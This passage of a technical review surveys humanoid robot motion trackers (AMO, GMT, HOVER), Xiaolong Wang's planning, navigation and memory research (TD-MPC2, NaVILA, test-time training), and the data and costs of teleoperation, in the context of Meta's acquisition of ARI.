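Motion-capture recordings contain much more walking and gesturing than bending to the floor or twisting sideways, and a policy trained on them has the same limits. In *AMO*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how far ExBody2 could move the G1's torso on command. The torso could bend about 27° forward, but turn only 6° sideways and lean about 4°.

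Their solution was to calculate the missing poses. They took arm movements from recordings, combined them with random torso angles and heights, and used trajectory optimisation to find leg and waist positions for each combination. This method searches for the movement with the lowest cost:

cost = posture error + motor effort + balance error + torso-angle error + height error

It also limits the forces at the feet so that the feet don't slip or tip. The search is too slow to run on a moving robot, so the team trained a small network on its solutions. Given the arm position and the desired torso angle and height, the network immediately outputs reference angles for the legs and waist. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, follows these references while keeping the robot upright.

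With AMO, the G1's torso could bend 90° forward, turn about 90° to each side and lean 27°. The waist motor allows only 30° of forward bend, so the legs provided the rest. In simulation, the average height error while standing was 1.5 cm, compared with 11.7 cm for the same policy without the calculated references. That version had barely learned to crouch, because changing height requires several joints to move together. AMO also reached a height of 40 cm, below the 50 to 80 cm range used in training. However, a version trained with random arm movements followed sideways turns more accurately.

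AMO's optimisation assumes that both feet are on the ground, so it doesn't calculate how to bend mid-stride. The arms also move without regard to the robot's balance. A person who starts to fall may throw out an arm, but AMO leaves recovery to the legs and waist. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Gifts from Amazon, Qualcomm and Meta supported the work, so Meta was helping to fund Wang's laboratory about a year before it bought his company.

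### GMT: one policy for thousands of motions

GMT (General Motion Tracking) uses a single policy instead of ExBody2's separate specialists. Chen and colleagues trained it for the G1 on 8,925 clips, totaling 33 hours of movement, after removing motions the robot could not perform.

Such collections contain far more walking than kicking, so random sampling would waste much of the training on easy movements. GMT cuts long recordings into pieces of up to 10 seconds and practises the difficult ones more. It starts by allowing large errors and tightens the limit each time the policy completes a clip. After a clip reaches the strictest limit, its sampling weight is

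weight = (largest error/0.15)⁵, up to a maximum of 1

A clip whose largest error is 0.075 gets a weight of 1/32, so the policy trains on it 1/32 as often as on a clip whose largest error is 0.15.

The teacher is a mixture of experts, in which several networks each output an action and another network blends the actions. If the experts output actions *a*₁ to *a*_n, the robot receives *p*₁*a*₁ + … + *p*_n*a*_n, where the weights *p* add up to 1 and change with the situation. In a test that combined standing, kicking and walking backward, different experts became dominant in different phases.

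In simulation, GMT's average position error was 42.1 mm on one test set and 45.2 mm on another. ExBody2, which the team rebuilt and trained on the same data, had errors of 50.3 and 58.4 mm. On the first set, removing the mixture of experts raised GMT's error by only 0.5 mm, and removing the selective practice raised it by 1.5 mm. Both components helped more on difficult motions.

A less prominent feature of GMT, a preview of the upcoming motion, made a larger difference on that set. The policy receives the next two seconds of the recording as well as the next pose, and without this preview its error rose by 4 mm. A preview is easy to provide for a recorded dance but harder when a person is steering the robot live, because the operator's next movements haven't happened yet.

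### HOVER: one controller for several kinds of command

Different devices produce different commands. A headset and hand controllers give the positions of the head and hands, an exoskeleton gives joint angles, and a joystick gives a speed. Researchers had usually trained a new policy for each type of command. In October 2024, before ExBody2, Nvidia's robotics group and its university partners, including Wang, described one policy that accepted all of these commands.

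He and colleagues first trained a teacher to imitate whole-body recordings on a simulated H1. They then trained a student, with each part of the command having a 50% chance of being hidden. In one attempt the student might receive hand positions and a walking speed, and in another only the joint angles of the upper body. The result, HOVER, supports more than 15 kinds of command and can switch between them while the robot is moving.

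The team compared HOVER in simulation with specialists based on four earlier systems, including ExBody. With the commands used by HumanPlus, another of these systems, HOVER's average position error was 182 mm, against 266 mm for the specialist. With OmniH2O's commands, the errors were 128 and 149 mm. He and colleagues suggest that learning several kinds of command together improves performance on all of them. But they trained HOVER by distillation from a teacher and the specialists directly by reinforcement learning, so some of HOVER's advantage could have come from the teacher.

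HOVER was also no better than the specialists at staying upright. In simulation, it completed 98.9% to 99.1% of motions without a fall, compared with 98.4% to 99.2% for the specialists.

### How much happened on a real robot

All five systems ran on physical humanoids, but most of the comparisons took place in simulation.

| System | Robot | Motion data | Tests with figures on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
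| ExBody | H1 | 780 clips | Body tilt in 14 motions |
| HOVER | H1 | Large retargeted collection | Tracking of 20 standing motions |
| ExBody2 | G1 | Filtered set from 1,919 recordings | Joint error in selected motions |
| AMO | G1 | Recorded arm movements and calculated poses | Two tasks, ten trials per setting |
| GMT | G1 | 8,925 clips | None |

GMT has the most impressive range of movements, including high kicks and crouched walking. The evidence from the real robot consists of pictures and videos, which show that the policy can transfer to hardware but not how often it fails.

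AMO is the only one of the five with hardware figures for completing a task. For each task, the team recorded 50 demonstrations by remote control and trained a second policy to give AMO its commands. The robot picked up a paper bag in 8 of 10 trials, carried it in 8 of 10 and put it down in 9 of 10. Li and colleagues call this "near-perfect". If each figure is the success rate for a stage once the previous one has worked, the robot would complete the whole task only about 58% of the time. In the other task, it picked up a bottle in 7 of 10 trials and threw it away in 10 of 10, so on the same assumption it would complete that task about 70% of the time.

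### Falls and contact with objects

In most of this work, a simulated attempt ends when the robot falls or drifts too far from the recording, so the policy learns to avoid falling but not what to do on the ground. Chen and colleagues removed crawling and fallen poses from their data, and a robot running GMT can't get up after a fall. GMT also receives no information about the terrain and wasn't built for slopes or stairs. Falls on a real robot are expensive, and Cheng and colleagues report that some broke parts of the H1.

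Contact with people and objects is a different problem, because a tracking reward trains the robot to hold a pose. If someone bumps into its arm, the policy will tend to push back. Cheng and colleagues described ExBody as compliant enough to hold hands and dance with a person. But *Compliant GMT* (October 2026) reports that newer general trackers are stiff and can behave unsafely when disturbed. It adds a small network that uses the robot's recent joint readings to adjust the target pose, so that the body yields when pushed.

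A correct pose may also put the hand in the wrong place. If a person's arm is 60 cm long and the robot's is 45 cm, the same joint angles leave the robot's hand 15 cm short at full reach. *ZeroWBC* (2026) addresses this by rewarding the robot more for matching the target positions of the hands, feet and pelvis in the room than for matching the joint angles. This partly reverses ExBody2's choice, which suited dancing better than picking up a box. Even GMT's average error of 42 mm, measured relative to the body, would often be enough to miss the handle of a cup. A robot needs vision or touch to correct the last few centimetres.

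### Choosing the motion

A tracker can't select the robot's movements. It can make the robot copy a recording of someone putting a cup in a sink, even if there is no cup or sink. Another system has to sense the room, select a suitable movement and adjust it if the cup isn't where it was in the recording.

Chen and colleagues tested GMT on movements that another model generated from written descriptions such as "the person is crouching". GMT followed them well in a simulator, but the other model had no information about the surroundings. ZeroWBC adds a camera image and generates the complete movement before the robot starts. The robot then carries out the movement without using new images. This can work for sitting on a sofa, but it fails if someone moves the sofa after the image is taken.

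A more flexible approach is to keep choosing new movements as the robot works. *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model that outputs compact codes for body movement and commands for the hands. A tracker called SONIC turns the codes into movements of a G1. The system completed 25 of 40 trials on four real tasks, such as moving a chair and carrying a box, while the best competitor completed 16. The failures could have come from the model, the hands or the tracker, but even with a strong tracker, the system was not reliable at ordinary tasks.

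### The trackers of 2026

By late 2026, GMT was no longer particularly large. In *Humanoid Generative Pre-Training for Zero-Shot Motion Tracking*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on 2 billion frames of movement. GMT's 33 hours are about 6 million frames at 50 per second, so the newer model used more than 300 times as many. It can follow motions outside its training data without further training. *UniTracker* (2025) reports that one policy followed more than 8,100 motions on a humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom.

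Endurance has also improved. *OmniTrack* (2026) describes a G1 that followed motions outdoors for an hour without a reset, until its battery ran out. This is stronger evidence of reliability than short clips, though it was a single run and the robot was not doing chores.

The mixture-of-experts design is still in use. *MAPO* (2026), from November, finds that the usual training algorithm can wrongly estimate how much an update has changed the policy, and then make the next change too large or too small. *MAPO* avoids this by alternating between training the experts and training the network that selects them. It reports the highest success rate among the methods it compares, but these trackers don't share a standard test on real robots, so it is hard to say which is best.

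General motion trackers from several groups were available when Meta bought ARI, so skill at motion tracking alone probably wouldn't have distinguished the company. Choosing movements and handling objects were less settled problems, and ARI's stated interest in general-purpose agents and learning from people related more to those.

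## What did Wang's work at UC San Diego and Nvidia add on planning, navigation and memory?

Much of Wang's other research dealt with choices that a motion tracker can't make, such as which action to take next, which way to walk and what to remember. TD-MPC2 plans by testing actions in a learned model of the world. In NaVILA, a vision-language model gives walking directions in words. Test-time training layers give a model a memory that keeps learning as the model processes its input. NaVILA worked on real legged robots, but the TD-MPC2 experiments were all in simulation, and those on test-time training layers used text and cartoons.

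### Wang's position at Nvidia

Wang worked with Nvidia while he was a professor at UC San Diego. His biography in NYU's *Colloquium Details* describes him as a visiting professor at Nvidia Research. Nvidia's page for him gives no dates, but he listed Nvidia as an affiliation on papers in December 2024 and April 2025, the month before ARI's founding. By 1 May 2026, SiliconANGLE was calling him a former Nvidia researcher. The connection may go back further, since Nvidia's page includes a project from 2022, but he could have written that paper with Nvidia's staff without holding a post there.

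The page lists 13 projects, nearly all in computer vision. GroupViT, the 2022 project, learned to divide pictures into objects by training on 30 million captioned images without pixel labels, as Wang wrote at the time. COLMAP-Free 3D Gaussian Splatting reconstructs a scene in three dimensions from video without first calculating the camera's positions. HOIDiffusion generates realistic examples of hands holding objects, and SpatialRGPT helps vision-language models reason about where things are. Wang also contributed to HOVER, the humanoid controller from Nvidia's robotics group.

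TD-MPC2 lists UC San Diego as its three authors' only affiliation and was not an Nvidia project. Wang did the first work on test-time training layers as a UC San Diego researcher too, and listed Nvidia only on the later video paper.

### TD-MPC2: planning inside a learned model

A policy trained by behaviour cloning goes straight from an observation to an action. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) developed their 2022 system into a method that compares hundreds of possible actions before each move. This requires a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action.

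An encoder *h* compresses the observation *s* into a state *z*, a list of 512 numbers in the standard version. Four other networks use *z*: *d* predicts the next state after an action, *R* predicts the immediate reward, *Q* predicts the total reward from then on (the value), and *p* proposes a promising action. The model does not predict the next camera image. To pick up a cup, a robot has to know where the handle will be, but predicting the pattern on the floor tiles does not help.

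Training reduces this quantity over short stretches of recorded experience:

*L* = Σ_t λ^t × [20 × ‖*d*(*z*_t, *a*_t) − *h*(*s*_{t+1})‖² + 0.1 × *L*_reward + 0.1 × *L*_value]

The first term compares the predicted next state with the encoding of the robot's next observation. *L*_reward and *L*_value measure the model's errors in predicting the reward and value. λ is 0.5, so an error at each step into the future counts half as much as the same error one step earlier.

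Nobody can observe the value directly, because it depends on rewards that haven't arrived yet. The training target for it is therefore

*q* = *r* + γ × *Q*(next state, action proposed by *p*)

where *r* is the reward the robot just received and γ makes later rewards count slightly less. Hansen and colleagues set γ at 0.99 for their longest tasks and 0.95 for shorter ones. If γ is 0.99, the reward is 1 and the model estimates the next state's value at 20, the target is 20.8. This is temporal-difference learning, the "TD" in the name. Since the target contains the model's own estimate, an overestimate could reinforce itself. Hansen and colleagues reduced this risk by training five value networks and using the lower of two picked at random.

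When the robot acts, the software scores a sequence of three actions by adding up the predicted rewards and the value at the end:

score = *R*(*z*_0, *a*_0) + γ*R*(*z*_1, *a*_1) + γ²*R*(*z*_2, *a*_2) + γ³*Q*(*z*_3, *a*_3)

One planning step goes like this:

1. The encoder turns the current observation into *z*_0.
2. The software takes the plan from the previous step, shifts it forward by one action, and uses it as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution over action sequences.
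3. It considers 512 sequences. The network *p* proposes 24 of them, and the rest are random draws from the distribution.
4. The world model predicts the outcome of each sequence, and the software keeps the 64 with the highest scores.
5. An average of those 64, weighted towards the best, becomes the new centre, and their spread sets the new width. The software repeats the sampling and scoring six times in all, or eight if the robot has at least 20 degrees of freedom.
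6. The robot carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again.

Suppose one sequence moves the hand around a chair leg towards the cup, with predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 0.2 and a final value of 6. With γ at 0.99, it scores 6.0. Another sequence reaches straight forward and gets stuck, with rewards of 0.5 at each step but a final value of only 3, so it scores 4.4. The planner chooses the first. Three steps may cover only a fraction of a second, so the learned value has to account for everything that happens later, and more careful planning won't help much if that value is wrong.

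Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated tasks, including controlling a running dog, a humanoid and a hand with 39 simulated muscles. Using the same settings for every task, it did better overall than three established methods in each of the four collections. The hardest manipulation task required a robot arm to pick up any of 74 objects. TD-MPC2 succeeded more than 60% of the time after 14 million steps of practice, while the other methods hadn't learned the task at all.

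The team also trained single models on 80 tasks at once. A model with 1 million parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 16.0 out of 100, one with 48 million scored 68.0, and one with 317 million scored 70.6. Hansen and colleagues saw no sign that the gains had levelled off, but the last increase made the model more than six times as large and added only 2.6 points, which is weak support for going larger. The result on new tasks may matter more to a robot company. After the same small amount of practice on ten new tasks, a model pretrained on 70 others scored about twice as high as one trained from scratch.

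All of these experiments ran in simulation. In most, the model received exact measurements from the simulator, and the tests with images covered only ten tasks at 64 by 64 pixels. Two related projects used real robots: *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023), which Wang co-wrote, and MoDem-V2 (2023), a manipulation system to which Hansen contributed. Hansen and colleagues cite MoDem-V2 when they warn that giving a learned model full control of a robot could cause catastrophic failures without added safety checks.

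Wang and Hansen then applied world models to humanoids in *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers*, a 2025 conference paper according to ML Anthology's *Wang, Xiaolong*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an August 2026 text, ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest methods of its kind for controlling continuous movement. The same text lists reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems, and a household robot would need both.

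### NaVILA: walking directions in words

A robot that has to fetch a cup from another room must first find the room. A large vision-language model can work out the route, but it takes more than half a second to answer, and a legged robot has to correct its balance many times in that period. An-Chieh Cheng, Kautz and colleagues (2024), in *NaVILA*, therefore divided the job between two models. (This is a different Cheng from ARI's co-founder.)

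The vision-language model receives the instruction, the current camera image and a few earlier images. It outputs a short text command, such as "turn right 30 degrees" or "move forward 75 cm". Simple software extracts the direction and the number and converts them into a speed and a duration. The robot always walks forward at 0.5 metres per second and turns at 30° per second, so these two commands last 1 second and 1.5 seconds respectively.

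A separate policy, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, moves the legs to match the requested speed. It also uses a laser scanner to map the height of the ground and nearby obstacles, including glass that cameras can miss. If the vision-language model directs the robot into a table, the walking policy can steer around it. Because the two models communicate in words, a developer can reuse the vision-language model on a different robot by replacing only the walking policy.

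Using words for the commands also let the team train on video of people. They took 2,000 first-person tours from YouTube, estimated how the camera had moved, and converted the movement into the same kind of commands. Other AI models wrote matching instructions. This produced 20,000 examples without a robot or an operator. Training on these videos avoids most of the embodiment gap, since a robot can usually follow a person's path through a hallway. Copying a person's grip on a cup is harder, a problem Wang took up later in EgoVLA.

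On Room-to-Room, a standard test in simulated copies of real buildings, NaVILA reached the right place 54% of the time in buildings it had not seen. The best earlier system that also used a single ordinary camera scored 37%. When trained without the YouTube videos, NaVILA scored 49.7%. One system scored 61%, but it used panoramic images, depth data and a component trained in the same simulator to suggest where to walk.

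Such tests let a virtual robot slip through a 10 cm gap between two sofas, so the team built a version with realistic bodies and physics. The Go2, a four-legged Unitree robot, succeeded 50.2% of the time with its laser scanner and 36.2% without it. For the H1 humanoid, the figures were 45.3% with terrain sensing and 24.4% without. An imaginary robot that carried out every command perfectly would have succeeded 51.3% of the time. The Go2 with its scanner came close to that, so better walking could have added little, and most of its remaining failures came from the commands it was given.

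The team also gave real robots 25 instructions, three times each. Simple instructions had one or two parts, such as going to a chair and stopping. Complex ones had at least three parts and could lead the robot through several rooms. The overall success rate was 88%.

| Robot | Place | Simple instructions | Complex instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 | Workspace | 100% | 80% |
| Go2 | Home | 100% | 67% |
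| Go2 | Outdoors | 100% | 83% |
| Booster T1 humanoid | Workspace | 93% | 67% |
| Booster T1 humanoid | Outdoors | 89% | Not tested |

With GPT-4o in the same role, the Go2 completed 53% of the simple instructions in homes and none of the complex ones. The humanoid used the vision-language model without retraining, even though its camera was at a different height, which supports the case for commands in words. The team did not report tests of the humanoid in homes. NaVILA also had trouble recovering from its own mistakes. In one failed run, the robot started down a hallway correctly, then went off course and never reached the bedroom. NaVILA only handles walking, so another system would have to take over once the robot reached the sink or the cup.

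### Test-time training: a memory that keeps learning

Dobb-E, the home robot from Pinto's group, failed at moving an object between two identical shelves because its policy received only the current image. NaVILA used eight images in its real-world tests because more would have slowed it down. A robot that works for an hour needs a longer memory, and the usual ways of providing one either require a lot of computation or are unreliable.

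A transformer stores every token it has processed and compares each new one with all of them, so a sequence twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. A recurrent network compresses the past into a memory of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of computation, but details get lost. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) kept the fixed size but made the memory a small model, which stores information by being trained on it.

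Call the small model *f* and its adjustable numbers *W*. For each new token *x*_t, the layer takes one training step:

*W*_t = *W*_{t−1} − η∇ℓ(*W*_{t−1}; *x*_t)

Here ℓ is the error the small model makes, ∇ℓ is the direction in which changing *W* would increase that error fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The error is

ℓ(*W*; *x*) = ‖*f*(θ_K *x*; *W*) − θ_V *x*‖²

so the small model tries to predict one aspect of the token, θ_V *x*, from another, θ_K *x*. To read from the memory, the layer gives the updated model a third aspect and passes on the result, *z*_t = *f*(θ_Q *x*_t; *W*_t).

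Suppose *W* is a single number that starts at 0, *f* multiplies its input by *W*, and the first two aspects of a token are 1 and 2. The error is (0 × 1 − 2)² = 4 and its slope is −4. With η at 0.25, *W* rises to 1 and the error falls to 1. If the same token comes again, *W* rises to 1.5 and the error falls to 0.25. The worse the small model's prediction for a token, the more that token changes the memory.

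Ordinary training sets the three θ matrices before anyone uses the model. It adjusts them to make the whole network better at its real task, such as predicting the next word, and this determines what the memory will keep. Afterwards the θs stay fixed and only *W* keeps changing.

Sun and colleagues compared language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. With 2,000 tokens of text, the new layers did about as well as a transformer and Mamba, a popular recurrent design. With 8,000, they did better than Mamba for the same amount of computation. In a test with up to 32,000 tokens, Mamba stopped improving after about 16,000, while the new layers and the transformer kept improving. The more powerful version of the memory, a two-layer neural network, was slow on real chips, and Sun and colleagues left open whether its benefits would make up for that.

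Dalal, Koceja and colleagues (2025) then used the layers for video in *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training*. They started with a model that could generate only three-second clips and trained it further on about seven hours of *Tom and Jerry*. The model used ordinary attention within each three-second segment, and the new layers carried information across the whole minute, more than 300,000 tokens.

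People compared the videos in pairs without knowing which method had made each one. The new layers scored 34 points above the next-best method on the Elo scale used in chess, a modest lead that means a viewer would prefer the new method about 55% of the time. For 18-second videos, a simpler recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet led by 28 points. It was also faster in both training and generation for one-minute videos. All the methods still produced cartoons with errors, such as boxes that changed shape between segments and a piece of cheese that hung in the air instead of falling.

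Neither team tested the layers on a robot, though Sun and colleagues mention robots and other embodied agents as a future application. At the rate in the video experiment, an hour of images would be 18 million tokens. Full attention would need 3,600 times as many comparisons for an hour as for a minute, while the new layers would need only 60 times as many updates. But the video model read each sequence forwards and backwards, which a robot can't do while it is working.

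According to the summary of Wang's talk at NYU, his group aimed to build a robot foundation model with test-time training, using teleoperation data. The summary calls him an assistant professor, so he probably gave the talk before or around the time he received tenure in May 2025. This plan is the best available reason to suspect that ARI used test-time training, but it was for a university project. Neither ARI nor Meta has said that ARI's models contained test-time training layers, so any claim that they did is conjecture.

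*Video Generation Models*, an October 2026 survey by researchers elsewhere, describes layers of this kind as an efficient way to handle long sequences. It groups them with methods that adjust a model to a single input while the model is in use.

### What Meta could have meant by "self-learning"

Meta expected Pinto and Wang's team to bring expertise in "self-learning", among other things. If SiliconANGLE was right to interpret this as trial and error, TD-MPC2 is the closest match in Wang's work. It improves by acting, observing the reward and updating its world model. NaVILA's walking policy also learned by trial and error, but only in simulation, before deployment on a robot. NaVILA's vision-language model learned from examples.

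Trial and error would be slow on a real humanoid. If each step took a fiftieth of a second, the 14 million steps behind TD-MPC2's best result on the 74 objects would take 78 hours, not counting the time to put the objects back. Pretraining would reduce this. The robot would also need a reward, and a real kitchen has no simulator to calculate one. Hansen and colleagues suggest using people's judgements or the similarity between the current scene and a goal, but they call large-scale training on such rewards an unsolved problem.

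Test-time training fits the word "self-learning" in another way, because the model creates its own training signal from whatever it observes, without a reward or a label. Wang and Pinto worked together on an earlier form of this in a 2021 paper on policies that keep adapting after deployment, which Sun and colleagues cite as test-time training for robot manipulation. This may be the likeliest meaning of "self-learning", since it is the only one of these methods that both founders had published on together, but Meta's phrase is too short to confirm this.

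The newer layers alone would not make a robot better at its chores from week to week. They start each new sequence with the same *W*, so what the memory learned in the previous sequence is lost unless a developer saves it. They also reduce the error in predicting the input, which doesn't measure whether the cup reached the sink. TD-MPC2 keeps what it learns and measures success, but only if someone supplies the reward.

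## How are humanoids taught by remote control, and what does it cost?

In teleoperation, a person typically wears a headset and controls the humanoid as it does a task, and a policy learns to imitate the recordings. An hour or two of data can be enough for a handful of tasks, but collecting it requires a robot and often two people. Before starting the company, ARI's founders helped build several well-known systems of this kind at their universities, one in partnership with Nvidia.

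### One demonstration, step by step

ARI's co-founders Cheng and Wang built one such system at UC San Diego with a colleague at MIT. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Open-TeleVision*, describe how it works. Suppose that an operator uses it to make an H1 humanoid pick up a can:

1. An Apple Vision Pro headset tracks the operator's head, wrists and fingers and sends their positions to a server.
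2. The server works out joint angles that place the robot's hands relative to its head as the operator's hands are to theirs. This is retargeting again, but it now has to happen live.
3. The robot moves to those angles, and a motorised neck turns its head along with the operator's.
4. Two cameras on the robot's head send back a separate picture for each eye, so the operator can judge depth.
5. The operator sees any error and corrects it.

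The loop repeats 60 times a second while the computer stores the images and joint positions. The operator strikes a fixed pose to stop the recording. The pose stays in the data, so the policy also learns to signal when it has finished.

The policy is a transformer that takes the two camera images and the current joint positions and usually outputs the next second of movement. For the H1, each action has 28 numbers: seven for each arm, six for each hand and two for the neck. The policy therefore learns where the robot should look as well as how to move its hands. It doesn't control the legs, which stay still.

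### Fitting a human hand to a robot hand

Arms are fairly easy to retarget, because only the wrist has to be in the right place and the elbow can go wherever the robot's joints allow. Fingers are harder. The simplest method is to copy each joint's angle. Iyer, Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *OPEN TEACH*, a paper from Pinto's group, that this works for every finger except the thumb. If the robot's finger is 10 cm long and the operator's is 8 cm, copying the angles of a straight finger puts the robot's fingertip 2 cm further out. A thumb and finger that meet on the operator's hand can then miss each other on the robot's.

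Many systems therefore match the positions of the fingertips. At each time step *t*, Open-TeleVision looks for the joint angles *q*_t that minimise

Σ_i ‖α*v*_i − *f*_i(*q*_t)‖² + β‖*q*_t − *q*_{t−1}‖²

Here *v*_i is a line between two points on the operator's hand, such as the wrist and the tip of the index finger, and *f*_i(*q*_t) is the matching line on the robot's hand. The factor α corrects for hand size and is 1.1 for the H1's hand. The second term penalises sudden changes. For example, if one joint is at 40° and the best match is 60°, the software might minimise (*q* − 60)² + 0.25(*q* − 40)², which gives 56°. This smooths out jitter in the hand tracking but makes the robot lag slightly behind the operator.

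Pinching shows what goes wrong when the robot's hand and the operator's have different proportions. Suppose the operator's thumb and index finger meet. The robot's index finger can reach the matching point, but its thumb stops 2 cm short. If the formula contains only lines from the wrist to the fingertips, moving the index finger towards the thumb adds to the index finger's error, so the 2 cm gap stays and the robot can't hold anything thin.

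Open-TeleVision adds lines from the thumb tip to the tips of the index and middle fingers. If the index finger moves *x* cm towards the thumb, the part of the cost that changes is now

*x*² + (2 − *x*)²

which is smallest at *x* = 1, so the gap shrinks to 1 cm. A designer who makes the pinch count nine times as much gets *x* = 1.8 and a gap of 2 mm. The index finger ends up further from its matching position, but the robot can hold the object.

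A single value of α also can't suit every pose. *Geometric Retargeting* (2025) compares the space human fingertips can reach with that of the Allegro, a common robot hand, and finds the human space narrower and more curved. *Teleopit* (2026) avoids the scale factor by matching the direction of each finger segment. This doesn't guarantee that a pinch closes either, so *Teleopit* adds a term that pulls the fingertips together during a pinch but never pushes them apart. *Dexterous Teleoperation of 20-DoF ByteDexter Hand via Human Motion Retargeting* (2025) describes a method that brings the robot's fingertips closer together than the operator's so they squeeze the object.

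Some teams don't have the robot copy the operator's finger movements. In *TWIST2*, Ze, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a humanoid with three-fingered hands and found that mapping five fingers onto three was unintuitive, so their operators press a button to open or close the hand.

### What Open-TeleVision's policies could do

Cheng and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task. They tested it with both cameras and with the left camera alone.

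| Task | Demonstrations | Success, two cameras | Success, one camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cans by colour (H1) | 10 | Pick 92%, place 88% | Pick 46%, place 52% |
| Sorting cans by colour (GR-1) | 10 | Pick 87%, place 60% | Pick 73%, place 63% |
| Inserting cans into slots (H1) | 20 | Pick 90%, insert 87% | Pick 47%, insert 63% |
| Folding a towel twice (H1) | 20 | 100% at all four stages | 60% when moving the towel, otherwise 100% |
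| Unloading tubes from a box (H1) | 20 | 100% at all three stages | Extract 70%, pass 95%, place 100% |

The demonstrations were long, and each one for can sorting on the H1 covered ten cans. Still, the recordings for all five rows total about 100 minutes, which is very little data for work as precise as putting 5.6 cm cans into slots about 7.6 cm wide.

However, the percentages are for single stages. If the stages are independent, the H1 would sort one can correctly 81% of the time and all ten only about 12% of the time. Each task had only five test runs, so the towel's 100% means five successes out of five, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%.

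The second camera helped most when the robot had to judge distance. With one camera, the H1 picked up 23 of 50 cans, compared with 46 with two, and it sometimes pressed its hands too hard on the table while moving the towel. The second camera made no useful difference when the GR-1, a humanoid from Fourier, placed cans. The GR-1's gripper hid the can's colour, and the policy had only about a second of memory, so the colour was probably no longer in memory when the policy had to choose a bin. When the team put coloured labels on the cans, correct placement rose from 60% to 100%.

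Seeing depth helped the operators too. Four graduate students tried all the tasks after about five minutes of practice. They always succeeded with a picture for each eye, but with a single picture they succeeded 71% of the time at inserting cans and 50% at unloading tubes. Depth also cut their average times by 27% to 32%.

### Walking, hands and a cheaper headset

In *Mobile-TeleVision*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) let the H1 walk while an operator controlled its arms. The arms follow the operator directly, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning controls the legs. To help with balance, another network uses the last second of arm movement to give the leg policy a summary of what the arms will probably do in the next second. When pushed while standing, the robot steadied itself in 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 seconds without this prediction.

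The operator steers the legs with pedals, or a second person steers them with a joystick. Under remote control, the H1 took a bottle of water from a fridge and delivered it, and pushed a wheelchair alongside a person. Lu and colleagues give no success rates for these tasks. They acknowledge that managing so many controls is mentally tiring. Averaged over a task, the robot's wrists were up to 4.4 cm from their targets along one axis, an error the operator can see and correct by reaching a little further.

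Wang's group worked on hands before humanoids. *AnyTeleop* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a project with Nvidia, used an ordinary camera instead of a headset and could adapt to different arms and hands. The operator succeeded in 86 of 100 tries, ten at each of ten tasks, compared with 70 using an older system. The biggest gain was in stacking two cups (7 successes instead of 3), which the team attributed to closing the gap between the fingertips.

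Ding, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Bunny-VisionPro*, moved to a headset and two arms, and added software that keeps the arms from hitting each other. They succeeded in 95 of 100 tries on the same ten tasks, though with a different hand. Their policies for longer tasks, trained on 30 demonstrations per task, were less reliable. The robot wiped a glass in 7 of 10 trials, and swept a floor and prepared coffee in 4 of 10 each.

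Open Teach, the system from Pinto's group, runs on Meta's $500 Quest 3 headset, and one of its authors worked at Meta. Operators used it to control robot arms, hands and the Stretch in 38 tasks, but did not control a humanoid. Iyer and colleagues trained policies for ten of the tasks, six of them in simulation, and report an average success rate of 86%. The policies for the four tasks on a real robot succeeded in 31 of 40 trials (78%), after three to six demonstrations each and some further reinforcement learning.

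### What the recordings cost

The speed of recording demonstrations depends heavily on the task. Bunny-VisionPro's collection times work out to about 123 successful demonstrations an hour for putting a toy in a box, 40 for sweeping a floor and 33 for preparing coffee. In the three longest tasks, more than a quarter of attempts failed.

It also depends on the operator. Ze and colleagues report collecting 100 demonstrations with a humanoid in 15 to 20 minutes, or 300 to 400 an hour. Others have since measured the same system on harder tasks. In *HuMI* (2026), experienced users had a robot draw a sword and made 18 valid recordings in 15 minutes, or 72 an hour. In *HumanoidUMI* (2026), a novice with ten minutes of instruction tried to make a humanoid walk and deliver coffee, and got one valid recording in ten minutes. Both papers promote methods that need no robot during recording. That gave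 the researchers a reason to pick tasks that are awkward to teleoperate, but a household robot would have to walk and carry things.

Beginners do better with simpler robots, though still much worse than experts. In Open Teach's study, 15 new users succeeded 76% as often as an expert and took 2.25 times as long.

Many teams need a second person to reset the scene and the robot. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *EgoHumanoid-V2* that each demonstration on a G1 humanoid took 141 seconds of human labour, including setup, troubleshooting and resets. At that rate, two people working together produce about 51 demonstrations an hour. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour for robot arms.

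*PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) estimates that labour for teleoperation in North America costs about $290 per usable hour of data, with a range of $190 to $520, excluding the robot and the room. The team also got a quote of about $117 an hour for a full service in China. The North American estimate is rough because the team calculated it with an AI model and was comparing teleoperation with its own automated alternative. For equipment, *HumanScale* (2026) gives a price of about $20,000 for one station of ALOHA, a low-cost robot with two arms.

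A teleoperated collection as large as AIRoA-0's 16,151 hours of hand-held recordings would cost between $1.9 million and $4.7 million at the two hourly rates. At 14 minutes of recording per person-hour, it would take about 35 person-years. That price matters more to a startup than to Meta, ARI's new owner, which could easily pay it. For Meta, the limits on what the recordings contain are a stronger argument against teleoperation than the price.

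Recording people directly is appealing partly because it is faster than teleoperation. In *RoboPaint* (2026), teleoperation took 2.6 to 5.3 times as long as recording a person doing the same task, and the gap was largest for tasks that need two hands and careful control of force.

### No sense of touch, and few places

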